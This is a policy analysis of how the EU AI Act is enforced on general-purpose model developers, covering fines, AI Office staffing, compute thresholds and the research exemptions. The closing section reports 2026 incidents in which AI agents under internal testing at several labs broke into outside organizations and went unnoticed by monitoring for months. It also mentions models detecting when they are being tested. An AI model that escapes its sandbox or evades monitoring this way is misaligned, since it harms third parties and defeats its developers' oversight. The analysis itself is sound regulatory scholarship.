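If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Office require safeguards. It can also tell the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In an emergency, the Office can keep a model off the market before opening a formal case if the company appears at first sight to have broken the Act. A recall is much less useful once people have downloaded a model, because nobody can collect all the copies.

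Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Commission can also fine a company for refusing to provide information or access. Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to respond.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, or about eleven days of sales. A large developer in a hurry might accept that, so the power to keep a model off the market probably matters more. The limit is much harsher for small model developers. One with a turnover of €10 million could owe €15 million, while a hiring-software vendor of the same size could owe at most €300,000.

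### The first requests

According to Mätzler (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), the AI Office sent its first formal letters on 24 August 2026, under the heading "Simple request for information". A Commission spokesman told Borak (2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*) that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one.

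Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, said in Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had asked developers how they stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor a model after release. She wouldn't name the companies. Some makers of advanced models received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

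Mätzler reports that only providers of systemic-risk models had to answer the extra questions about Article 55. Many of the other questions were about copyright. The Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright law and pursued those that hadn't published a summary of their training data. So most companies' first contact with the new powers was about routine paperwork, even though the letters followed a series of hacking incidents at leading laboratories. If a company ignores a request, the Commission sends a second one, and can fine the company for ignoring that too.

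In October the Commission demanded answers from OpenAI and Anthropic about the risks of their models, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). AI agents from both companies had broken into outside organizations. The case raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is testing it, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

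Critics thought the EU had reacted slowly. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the July break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the break-in under the Act, but that doesn't show whether the notification came before the blog post. Before the August letters, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, said that Europe's response "has been silence" (Tech Policy Press, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

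### Why the Commission enforces these rules

National authorities enforce the Act's rules on hiring tools, but only the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can enforce the duties on model providers. The main reason given in the Act's explanatory recitals is to make the best use of expertise gathered in one place. Few people can test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and without a central office, 27 national authorities would compete to hire them.

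Central enforcement also prevents one country's weak regulator from affecting the whole EU. Under the GDPR, the authority of the country where a company has its main European base normally leads any case against it, so Ireland handles many cases against American technology companies. With the same arrangement for AI models, everyone in the EU would depend on the authority in whichever country the developers chose. Many governments were also not ready. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, Yicai reports, although the deadline was August 2025.

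The AI Office also oversees some AI systems. The original Act gave it power over AI systems built on a model from the same provider, to avoid overlapping responsibilities (Recital 161, reproduced by Springlex). The Digital Omnibus then made the Office "exclusively competent" for a list of systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75*. Under the new *Article 75c*, the Office can formally decide that a provider has broken the rules for these systems, and it then has five years to enforce the decision.

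The American company would therefore answer to Brussels for both its model and its chatbot, including chatbot harms that stay within one country. It would avoid dealing with two sets of officials who might disagree about the same product. But the Brussels office is short of staff, and it will have to divide their time between complaints about ordinary chatbots and the assessment of biological risks.

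### How many people the Office has

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that uses the new powers over models. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gives a similar figure for all the Office's AI safety staff. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter asked for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. They noted that the UK's AI Security Institute, which has no law to enforce, recruited staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by paying more than usual government salaries, hiring faster and approaching candidates directly. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

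The Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These advisers provide expertise but add little to the Office's total working hours.

If a thorough evaluation of one model takes five people three months, the 36 staff could evaluate 28 models a year, working on nothing else. That might be enough for the leading models of a dozen companies, provided that the systemic-risk class stays small.

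### Whether the threshold picks out the right models

The same drafting experts wrote the chapter assuming that only five to 15 companies would have to follow the systemic-risk rules, but that number may grow. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, they said the threshold of 10^25 operations had suited the handful of models above it when the Act passed, but warned that estimates pointed to hundreds of such models within a few years, most of them well behind the best. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, give companies a quick way to contest it, look into measures other than computing power, and announce that it would apply the duties only to risks specific to the most capable models.

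The threshold can also miss capable models, because it measures computing instead of ability. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given ability to a third each year. A model that needed 3 × 10^25 operations in 2024 would need 10^25 in 2025 and about 3 × 10^24 in 2026, well below the threshold. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers and get much of its ability with a fraction of the computing.

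The Act has a remedy for each of these errors. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, accept a company's argument that its large model is harmless, and designate a small model that is dangerous. But the Office has to notice the small model first, and with a staff of 36 it could easily miss one.

Lawmakers know the training-compute threshold is crude, but it has practical advantages. A company knows how much compute it will use before training begins, and the AI Office can check that figure against chip purchases and electricity bills. Test results arrive only after training, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. The threshold works best for choosing which models to examine, with tests then determining what the company has to do.

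Raising the threshold could be a mistake for some harms. If the rules covered only the few leading models, an attacker who wants help with a virus could turn to a badly guarded model two years behind them. But if people can already download an equally capable model, the AI Office's time is better spent elsewhere. The right threshold for biological risk therefore depends on how capable the best freely available model is, which Article 51 leaves out.

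### A voluntary code and a company's own limits

Signing the Code is optional, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. CSET names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral AI as supporters at the time, and the Commission has since said that most of the relevant providers have signed.

A company that refuses to sign the Code still has to obey Article 55. It must prove by other means that its testing and safeguards are adequate, and it can expect more questions from regulators. Signatories have an easier time because regulators will treat following the Code as evidence that they comply with the Act. CSET calls this a "presumption of conformity", but the Act uses that term for harmonised standards and provides only that companies may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance.

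A more serious weakness is that each company decides how much risk is acceptable. In the uplift study, the company chose its limit of 30 points, and a competitor could choose 50 for the same danger. CSET replies that companies must set their limits in advance, so they cannot adjust them when a launch is near. This is only partly true, because the Code lets a company update its Framework. The company must still explain the change and record it in a log that the AI Office receives. If, a month before a launch, a company raised its limit from 30 to 50, the Office would at least know, and could ask why or evaluate the model itself.

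The Code improves on what companies did before it, though it falls short of an ideal law. CSET cites a review in which fewer than half the firms reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, such as biological or cyber terrorism, and found that hardly any had defined an acceptable level of risk. The EU also has no obvious numerical limit to impose. A regulator can tell a lift manufacturer how much weight a cable must hold because engineers have broken many cables, but nobody has comparable experience with AI models and pandemics. Letting companies set their own limits for a few years would allow the Office to compare their reasoning and perhaps settle on a common minimum. But a company could set its risk limit too high and cause a disaster before anyone notices the mistake.

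Companies have to publish no more than summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Researchers and journalists can therefore check little themselves and depend mostly on the AI Office, outside evaluators and people inside the companies. The Code forbids signatories from retaliating against evaluators who publish their findings responsibly, and a company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

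In 2025 the drafting experts also asked for a dedicated whistleblower channel. The Office now has one, and of its three complaint routes, only that one accepts anonymous reports, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. Another route is for companies that build on someone else's model, so the vendor of the CV tool could complain if the American company withheld documentation the vendor needs.

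## Checking whether the EU's two sets of rules follow the reach of harm

The AI Act puts biased hiring software under its product rules and help with biological weapons under its rules for the most capable models. Sorting harms by whether they cross borders would divide these two the same way. But two well-chosen examples can make almost any pattern look real, so a fair check has to cover everything on the two lists, as well as the harms on neither.

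### Sorting both lists

*Annex III* lists eight areas of sensitive use that can make an AI system high-risk. The nearest equivalent for the most capable models is in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which names four specified systemic risks and gives twelve wider examples that companies must draw on when they look for other risks. The two lists overlap, since harmful manipulation, a specified risk, can damage democratic processes, which is among the examples.

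Whether a harm is contained depends on where the victims are and whether the deploying country could have prevented the damage, which are two of the five questions for sorting harms. The table gives the answers to both for the typical case. It lists items that commonly take both a domestic and a foreign form as "either".

| List | Item | Typical victims | Who could prevent it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
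| Annex III | Biometrics | People in the deploying country | Deploying country | Contained |
| Annex III | Critical infrastructure | Local people, or several countries if a power or digital network fails | Country where the fault starts | Either |
| Annex III | Education | Students in the deploying country | Deploying country | Contained |
| Annex III | Employment | Mostly workers and applicants in the deploying country | Deploying country | Contained |
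| Annex III | Essential services | Benefit claimants, borrowers and patients in the deploying country | Deploying country | Contained |
| Annex III | Law enforcement | Suspects and crime victims in the deploying country | Deploying country | Contained |
| Annex III | Migration and borders | Asylum seekers in the country, or visa applicants abroad | Country they want to enter | Either |
| Annex III | Courts and elections | Litigants and voters | Their own country, unless foreigners run the campaign | Either |
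| Specified risk | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Potentially everyone | Country of the attacker or developer | Spilling |
| Specified risk | Loss of control | Potentially everyone | Country of the developer or operator | Spilling |
| Specified risk | Cyber offence | People in the target countries | Country of the attacker or developer, and the target in part | Spilling |
| Specified risk | Harmful manipulation | One country's public or leaders | Their own country, unless foreigners are responsible | Either |
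| Wider example | Major accidents | People near the site | Country where the site is | Contained |
| Wider example | Critical sectors or infrastructure | Local people, or several countries if a network fails | Country where the fault starts | Either |
| Wider example | Public mental health | Users in each country | Each country, if the company values its market | Contained |
| Wider example | Freedom of expression and information | Users in each country | Each country, if the company values its market | Contained |
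| Wider example | Non-discrimination | People in the deploying country | Deploying country | Contained |
| Wider example | Privacy and personal data | Users in each country | Each country, if the company values its market | Contained |
| Wider example | Environment | Everyone, through greenhouse gases | Countries with the data centers and power plants | Spilling |
| Wider example | Non-human welfare | Animals in the deploying country | Deploying country | Contained |
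| Wider example | Economic security | Workers at home, or savers in many countries if markets crash | Country where the trouble starts | Either |
| Wider example | Democratic processes | One country's voters | Their own country, unless foreigners interfere | Either |
| Wider example | Concentration of power | Citizens of one country, or of many if a global company gains the power | Country where the group seeking power is based | Either |
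| Wider example | Illegal, hateful or false content | Usually people in the perpetrator's country | Perpetrator's country | Contained |

The areas of Annex III where harm stays in one country are fairly easy to identify. The European Commission's examples of biometric systems include cameras that help identify offenders after trouble in a stadium and call-center software that infers customers' emotions. Nearly all the people affected are in the country where the system is used, and they can complain, sue and vote there.

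Infrastructure is harder to classify because some failures stay local and others cross borders. On 28 April 2025, a failure that began in the Spanish electricity grid blacked out Portugal as well. Nobody has blamed AI for it, but a faulty AI controller could start a failure that spreads the same way. The European grid also extends to countries outside the EU, such as Ukraine and Turkey, which had no vote on the AI Act. By contrast, the harm from faulty traffic lights in Madrid would stay in Madrid. The high-risk rules may cover only part of the danger, because McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the test in the Commission's draft guidelines as a "narrow gateway". An AI system must be intended as a safety component and meet further conditions, so software that only drafts electricity bills would not qualify.

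Harm from AI used in migration decisions can cross borders or stay in one country. If a Portuguese consulate in Brazil used AI to screen visa applications and wrongly refused people, the harm would strictly be a spilling one, because the victims would live in Brazil, whose government can't change Portugal's software. The same mistake about an asylum seeker already in Lisbon is contained, because the applicant can go to a Portuguese court. Portugal could correct both mistakes without a treaty, but its voters have less reason to care about the applicants in Brazil.

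Annex III also covers AI intended to influence how people vote. Portugal can enforce that rule against a Portuguese party, but a foreign influence operation will not assess its own software and enter it in an EU database, as the rule requires.

### How well the two lists match

Counting every "either" item as spilling, since a government has to plan for the form that it can't stop alone, gives this result:

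| | Contained | Spilling |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 5 | 3 |
| Systemic risks (the Code) | 7 | 9 |

If the Act followed the reach of harm exactly, all 24 items would be in the top left and bottom right cells, but only 14 are. If the "either" items count as contained instead, the number falls to 12, the average result of tossing a coin for each item.

Most of the mismatch comes from the Code's twelve wider examples, seven of which are contained. The remaining 12 items fit well, with 9 matching if "either" counts as spilling and 11 if it counts as contained. No specified risk is clearly contained, and no area of Annex III is clearly spilling. The wider examples also have less force, because a company must assess the four specified risks every time but can set a wider example aside after considering it. So the lists that bind companies most firmly roughly follow the reach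 of harm.

These counts are crude because they give a visa office the same weight as a pandemic, and another person could reasonably classify several items differently. For instance, chemical attacks usually stay local, and the first specified risk counts as crossing borders mainly because it includes contagious diseases.

### What makes a risk systemic

A match between the lists could be a coincidence. The test a company applies to a risk outside the four is better evidence of what the lawmakers had in mind, and that test doesn't mention damage to other countries.

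The Code's three essential characteristics of a systemic risk are the conditions of Article 3(65): a link to high-impact capabilities, a significant impact on the EU market, and spread along the value chain. Article 3(65) also uses the term "reach", which refers to how widely people use a model. Both reach and the value chain describe where the software goes, which may be quite different from where it causes harm.

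A contained harm can meet all three conditions. Suppose hospitals in all 27 member states let a leading model choose drug doses, a task older models did too badly to be trusted with, and the model makes the same mistake with children everywhere. The harm depends on an ability that only leading models have, affects health throughout the EU, and spreads through the products that hospitals buy. But it is still contained, because each country could stop it at home by removing the product from its hospitals.

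A harm that crosses borders can also fail the test for systemic risk. If someone in South Africa used a leading model to shut down hospital computers in Kenya, Kenya could not have changed the model or closed the attacker's account. The attack might not noticeably affect the EU market. The model's developer would still have to assess the risk of cyber offence, because the Code always requires that, but the damage in Kenya would not itself make the risk systemic.

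The Code adds six contributing characteristics that help companies judge whether a risk is systemic. The risk may grow with the model's capabilities, grow with the model's reach, develop faster than anyone can respond, set off chain reactions, be hard to reverse, or allow a few people or events to cause disproportionate damage. The last three correspond closely to three of the five sorting questions: whether a harm spreads, whether anyone can undo it, and how many failures it takes to put everyone at risk. The Code has no counterpart to the other two questions, about where the victims are and who could have protected them. It therefore covers much of what makes spilling harms dangerous but doesn't separate them from contained ones.

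The Act's explanatory text, on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, suggests the scale of harm lawmakers had in mind. The risks it lists include an event that sets off a chain reaction and harms a whole city, field of activity or community. A disaster can be terrible even if it stays within one city.

Lawmakers knew how to write a test based on the number of countries, since the Act defines a *widespread infringement* that way. Under Article 73, a provider must report such an infringement within two days instead of the usual 15. That deadline applies to high-risk systems, which fall under the part of the Act that supposedly deals with harms that stay in one country.

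Legal scholars disagree about how much the words "Union market" narrow the definition. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, call the restriction misguided because discrimination or damage to democracy may affect markets only indirectly. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, doubts that it matters much. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, refers to systemic risks "in the Union", and both laws are based on the EU's power over its internal market. Palumbo concludes that a large social harm that affects the market indirectly may qualify under either wording. That reading seems more practical, since almost any harm large enough to concern the AI Office will cause some financial loss. But both readings consider only effects within the EU, so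 neither makes the definition a test of whether a harm crosses borders.

### Discrimination and privacy among the model risks

Recital 110 lists bias, discrimination and threats to privacy alongside biological weapons and models that copy themselves. The Code's wider examples also include discrimination and privacy. If the systemic-risk rules were meant for harms that cross borders, bias, discrimination and privacy would not belong on these lists.

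Their presence in the list doesn't settle whether discrimination meets the legal test, because the risk must be specific to the most capable models, and software discriminated long before such models existed. Hacker and colleagues find mixed evidence. Some training methods reduce open bias in larger models, while subtle bias seems to increase with size in two model families. The hiring experiment by Gao and colleagues doesn't suggest a simple increase either, since the bias against Black applicants in a 2023 model had disappeared or reversed in later ones.

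Hacker and colleagues still conclude that large-scale discrimination qualifies, partly because people use the best models for many more purposes. They also argue that a risk can be specific to leading models even if weaker models pose it to a lesser degree. Weaker models may help a little with making a chemical weapon, but better ones help much more, and that risk is generally accepted as systemic.

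They reach the opposite conclusion about *hallucinations*, false statements that a model presents as fact. Hallucinations become rarer as models improve (one comparison found rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4), so they are hard to call specific to the most advanced models. This risk therefore probably falls outside the definition, even though false information can easily cross borders, as the Australian mayor's case showed.

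The largest survey on the subject also included discrimination. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to rate 27 safety measures against four systemic risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias and discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The researchers took these categories from Recital 110, so the survey shows that specialists in AI policy read the law as covering discrimination, but not that the 76 experts independently judged discrimination to be systemic.

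The ratings are more informative than the categories. Three measures stood out. More than 60% of the experts agreed that each would reduce every one of the four risks, and more than 40% included each in their preferred combination of measures:

| Measure | Experts who agreed it would reduce the risk, lowest to highest of the four |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70% to 91% |
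| Assessing risks before release | 70% to 86% |
| Outside audits before release | 62% to 87% |

Protection for whistleblowers and outside review of companies' testing methods also passed 60% for all four risks, though fewer experts chose them for their combinations. So the same checks may work both for harms that stay in one country and for harms that cross borders. However, only six of the experts worked in industry, and the ratings assumed that the law would require each measure and that competent regulators would supervise it. The experts also rated what they expected to work, without data from companies that had tried the measures.

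According to Hacker and colleagues, the present wording of the Code was a compromise. Some members of the drafting groups wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers, and others wanted equal attention for harms that were already affecting people. Large American technology companies and campaigners worried about human extinction both favored concentrating on extreme dangers. The Code ended up with a short compulsory list, mostly of extreme dangers, and a long optional one with nearly everything else. This argument about severity, evidence and cost seems to have produced the pattern in the two-by-two table without anyone needing to think about borders.

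The Code's examples of one harm on the optional list include sexual images of children and intimate images made without consent. New prohibitions covering both kinds of image took effect on 2 December 2026. They are among the 11 changes to the Act listed in the explainer *Digital Omnibus on AI*, none of which alters the eight areas of Annex III or the definition of systemic risk.

### Cross-border dangers that neither set covers

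Checking the 24 items shows only whether the Act put the harms it lists under the right set of rules. Some harms that cross borders fall under neither set, and the clearest example is harm from AI made specifically for biology.

Evo 2, which the nonprofit Arc Institute in California released in 2025, learned from DNA instead of text and can write new genetic sequences. Such a tool could one day help a skilled person design a more dangerous virus. The *EU AI Act* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, defines a general-purpose model as one that has "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A model that works only with DNA probably doesn't qualify. The Commission's 2025 guidelines support this reading, because they describe general-purpose models as ones that can produce language, images or video.

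Evo 2 would also fall below the systemic-risk threshold. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, so the usual estimate of its training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12), or about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, which is less than a quarter of the threshold. The high-risk rules don't cover it either, since Annex III has no entry for biological design. If a developer makes such a tool solely for scientific research, Article 2(6) exempts it from the whole Act. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data, but the AI Act did not require them to.

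Less capable general-purpose models are another gap. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, counts about 25 models above the threshold of 10^25 operations in 2025, and 63 that had reached 10^24 by the end of 2024. The Commission can designate a smaller model only if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the leading models. An old model that can still help a novice grow a virus may therefore no longer qualify once better ones appear.

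Hacker and colleagues propose to fix this by measuring every model against a roughly fixed standard, such as the best models of August 2024. The AI Office's guidelines reject a fixed standard. For biological risks, a fixed standard makes more sense, because a virus doesn't become harder to spread when better models appear. But it would add many ordinary models to the systemic-risk class each year, and the AI Office is already short of staff. A fixed standard for biological and cyber abilities alone would be easier to manage.

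Military AI is the Act's largest deliberate exclusion. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Armies mostly use weapons against people in other countries, so much of the harm from military AI crosses borders by design. It can also reach countries that nobody meant to attack. Several governments blamed Russia's military for NotPetya, the malware that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. If an EU country's army released similar malware with the help of its own AI system, the Act would not apply to that system.

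The exemption for military and national security uses applies to AI systems, so a general-purpose model sold to the public stays under the model rules even if an army buys it. The exemption is understandable, since member states kept national security for themselves in the EU treaties, but governments would need a separate agreement to deal with harms from the exempt systems.

The Act also excludes research and testing done before a model reaches the market, so it is unclear how far the Act covers an AI that escapes from its developer's laboratory.

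### Which line the Act actually draws

The single market is one of four other possible explanations for the division between the Act's two sets of rules. The EU feared that each member state would write its own AI laws and companies would face different requirements in every country. That fear explains why the EU acted, and why Article 3(65) refers to the "Union market". But both sets of rules prevent this fragmentation, so the fear can't explain why a harm falls under one set rather than the other.

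High-risk duties apply to systems and systemic-risk duties apply to models, so the distinction between models and systems matches the law exactly. But it nearly restates the rules, and it doesn't explain why software that sorts CVs is high-risk and a spam filter isn't, or why only some models have extra duties. Position in the supply chain, from model developers to employers, has the same weakness. One company can also hold several positions. OpenAI, for example, can build a model, turn it into a chatbot and use the chatbot in its own offices.

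The best explanation is that the high-risk rules depend on what people use AI for, and the systemic-risk rules depend on what a model can do. Annex III has 25 separate entries, and 24 of them describe systems by what they are "intended" to do. Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to the abilities of leading models. Five cases show how this account compares with the reach of harm:

| Case | Where the Act puts it | Prediction from reach of harm | Prediction from use and capability |
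|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool built on a small model | High-risk rules | High-risk rules | High-risk rules |
| Leading model that could help someone make a virus | Systemic-risk rules | Systemic-risk rules | Systemic-risk rules |
| Leading model that discriminates on a large scale | Possibly systemic-risk rules | High-risk rules only | Possibly systemic-risk rules |
| DNA model that could help someone design a virus | Neither | Systemic-risk rules | Neither |
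| Older, small model that can still help someone make a virus | Probably neither | Systemic-risk rules | Neither |

The reach of harm correctly predicts which set of EU rules applies in two of the five cases, while use and capability together do so in all five. The table includes the last three cases because the two explanations disagree about them, so the score exaggerates the difference. For most products that companies sell, both explanations give the same answer.

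The division between the EU's two sets of rules often matches the reach of harm, for two reasons. First, harms that need a leading model tend to be things like sophisticated attacks, which an attacker can direct at any country. Second, according to the Code, its drafters chose the four specified risks after "taking into account international approaches". Governments mostly use international meetings to discuss dangers they can't deal with alone, so a list drawn from those meetings will contain many harms that cross borders.

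Carey doubts that capability gives a firm line either. The standard for high-impact capabilities depends on existing models, and the threshold of 10^25 operations doesn't indicate which harms the law is meant to prevent. Carey borrows the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's phrase for legal terms that leave the real decision open, "empty formula-like obscurity". Carey argues that the Act has made scientists' uncertainty about AI a permanent feature of the law and left companies to decide what the risks are.

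Carey expects companies to concentrate on risks they can measure, and notes that a draft of the Code moved fundamental rights to a list for "potential consideration". The final version partly addresses this by requiring companies to consider discrimination and privacy when they list possible risks, but neither is among the four risks they must always assess.

Carey also objects that an ordinary chatbot may have almost no duties of its own, even though a powerful model's dangers reach people through it. The Code partly addresses this too, because companies should consider the software that others are likely to build with their models. The Omnibus addresses another part by putting a model developer's own chatbots under the AI Office. A small firm's chatbot that runs on someone else's model is still mostly outside these rules. This gap seems tolerable for biological risks, because regulating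 every such firm would be expensive and the model's developer can usually fix the problem for all of them. It is less tolerable for harm to children, which may depend on how the small firm designed its chatbot.

A vendor can tell in a few minutes whether its software sorts CVs, but a model developer may need months of tests to find out whether a risk is systemic, and the AI Office may still disagree. The uncertainty Carey describes therefore mainly affects the part of the Act that deals with the worst harms.

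### Whether the overlap makes sense

Discrimination, elections, infrastructure and privacy all come up in both of the Act's sets of rules. The aims in Article 1 are to improve the EU's internal market and protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and they don't require each harm to have only one set of rules. The overlap would be a mistake if the rules were meant to separate harms that stay in one country from harms that cross borders.

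The overlap is also useful because different companies can correct different causes of the same harm. The vendor of the CV tool can check whether it scores Brazilian diplomas fairly, but only the developer of the underlying model can change the training that made the model undervalue them. If each company misses one bias in five and their tests are independent, together they will miss about one in 25. If the vendor relies on the developer's test instead, they will still miss one in five.

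A correction by the developer would also reach every country where vendors use the model, and those countries would not need to agree on what counts as fair hiring.

The more time the AI Office spends on bias in models, the less it has for biological weapons, for which the EU has no second set of rules. Hacker and colleagues think the Commission will probably concentrate on the four specified risks at first and leave bias to the rules for high-risk systems. That would be reasonable if both sets of rules were in force, but the rules for hiring tools don't apply until December 2027. For another year, the duties on model developers are the main part of the Act that could push anyone to look for bias in the models behind those tools.

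## Applying EU market rules to harm that starts outside the EU market

The AI Act applies to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American companies, because they do business in the EU. This works well enough for products on sale there, but less well when a model does damage while its developer is still testing it. In 2026, models under test at all three companies got into the computers of outside organizations.

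### Which foreign companies the Act covers

Article 2 covers a provider anywhere in the world that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market. It also covers one that *puts a system into service* in the EU, meaning it supplies the system to its first user there or uses it there itself.

The Act can cover a company that keeps its software out of the EU if someone uses the software's output there. Suppose the Portuguese supermarket stops using its CV tool and pays an agency in Morocco to score applicants with software that nobody sells in the EU. The Act covers the agency because the supermarket relies on the scores in Portugal. It probably covers the software's provider as well, but Recital 22 mentions only output *intended* for use in the EU, so a provider that knew nothing about the Portuguese applicants could use that as a defense.

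The rule on output applies to AI systems and doesn't mention general-purpose models. The developer of a model that isn't part of any system comes under the Act only if it places the model on the EU market.

Neither rule depends on where the victims are. People in the EU have rights under the Act, such as the right to an explanation, but only against companies the Act already covers. The GDPR is broader because it also covers foreign companies, such as Clearview AI, when they monitor people in the EU.

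| Situation | Link to the EU | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|---|
| An American vendor sells a CV tool to a Portuguese supermarket | Product on sale | Yes |
| A Moroccan agency scores the supermarket's applicants with software not sold in the EU | Output used | Yes, at least to the agency |
| A Texan employer uses the American vendor's tool on applicants in Texas | None | Not to the employer |
| Agents running on an unreleased American model break into a French company | Victim | Disputed |

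### The exclusions for research and testing

Three provisions keep research out of the Act. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work on a model or system before it reaches the market or goes into service. The definition of general-purpose models in Article 3(63) leaves out unreleased models still in research, development or prototyping.

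Without exclusions for research and pre-release development, a doctoral student would need technical documentation for every experiment. But companies do their most demanding safety tests before release, when they know least about what a model can do. If a company loses control of a model during that period, the exclusions may still apply, even though supervision would be most useful then.

Article 2(8) has its own exception, for testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the rules. An example would be trying out a CV tool on actual applicants. Although the models got into real organizations, a company that planned a closed test and failed to keep it closed was not running a trial of this kind. A regulator could still argue that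 the test stopped being a laboratory test when the agents got out.

The exclusions give less protection to researchers who publish their work openly. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who share their work on platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face alongside their papers may be liable under the Act. A university group that uploads a modest model could therefore have duties that a company secretly testing a far more capable model claims not to have.

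### The escapes of 2026

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own. According to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased OpenAI model, and had behaved unexpectedly during an internal evaluation. OpenAI's monitoring had not raised the alarm. Drawing on an August talk by two OpenAI employees, Küsters reports in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the company discovered the agents' behavior about two months late, through an unrelated outage.

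The Code's five-day deadline for reporting such a breach starts only when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that takes two months to notice can report two months after the breach and still meet the deadline.

Similar reports followed from other companies, and one more from OpenAI:

| Developer | Outside organizations | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RubyGems, in May | The Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not reported it |
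| OpenAI | Hugging Face | Hugging Face and then OpenAI disclosed it in July |
| Anthropic | Three organizations | Anthropic disclosed it |
| Google | Three companies | Google disclosed it on 18 September |

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes the Google case as a cybersecurity test in which a Gemini model got into the companies' systems, treating them as part of the exercise.

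It is hard to say which countries these incidents affected. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, French founders and a large office in Paris. Both it and RubyGems, a public code library for the Ruby programming language, have users all over the world. Three campaign groups said in an open letter to EU leaders, summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), that AI systems attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents. In November the Commission was still asking the companies whether the EU was affected, and where.

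When an American company's AI agents break into another American company, American law can deal with both companies, and the harm may be contained. If the agents break into a company in Kenya, the result is a spilling harm by remote action, because Kenya had no way to make the developer test more carefully. The same laboratory failure could lead to either break-in. Nobody chooses in advance which computers escaped agents will reach, so a rule on testing has to assume that they could reach any country.

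The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew a similar lesson in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announced 40 experts' assessment of the Hugging Face break-in. The experts found that a local failure could spread across national borders and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but they also did not take the uncertainty as a sign that more capable agents will stay controllable.

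### Whether the Act covers a model under test

Küsters, who works on digital policy at the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, concludes that the Hugging Face break-in probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) excludes the evaluation because it was internal and the model was unreleased, and Article 55 requires only providers of models already on the market to report serious incidents. On this reading, a developer whose unreleased model attacks another company has no clear way to report the attack to the AI Office, and the public depends on the developer to disclose it voluntarily. Küsters compares this unfavorably with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as in regular service. Küsters wants the Commission to say how companies should report incidents from testing before release.

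OpenAI reported the July break-in to the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Act required this report, but warn that it may not require one next time. Herbosch also sits on the Commission's scientific panel, in a personal capacity.

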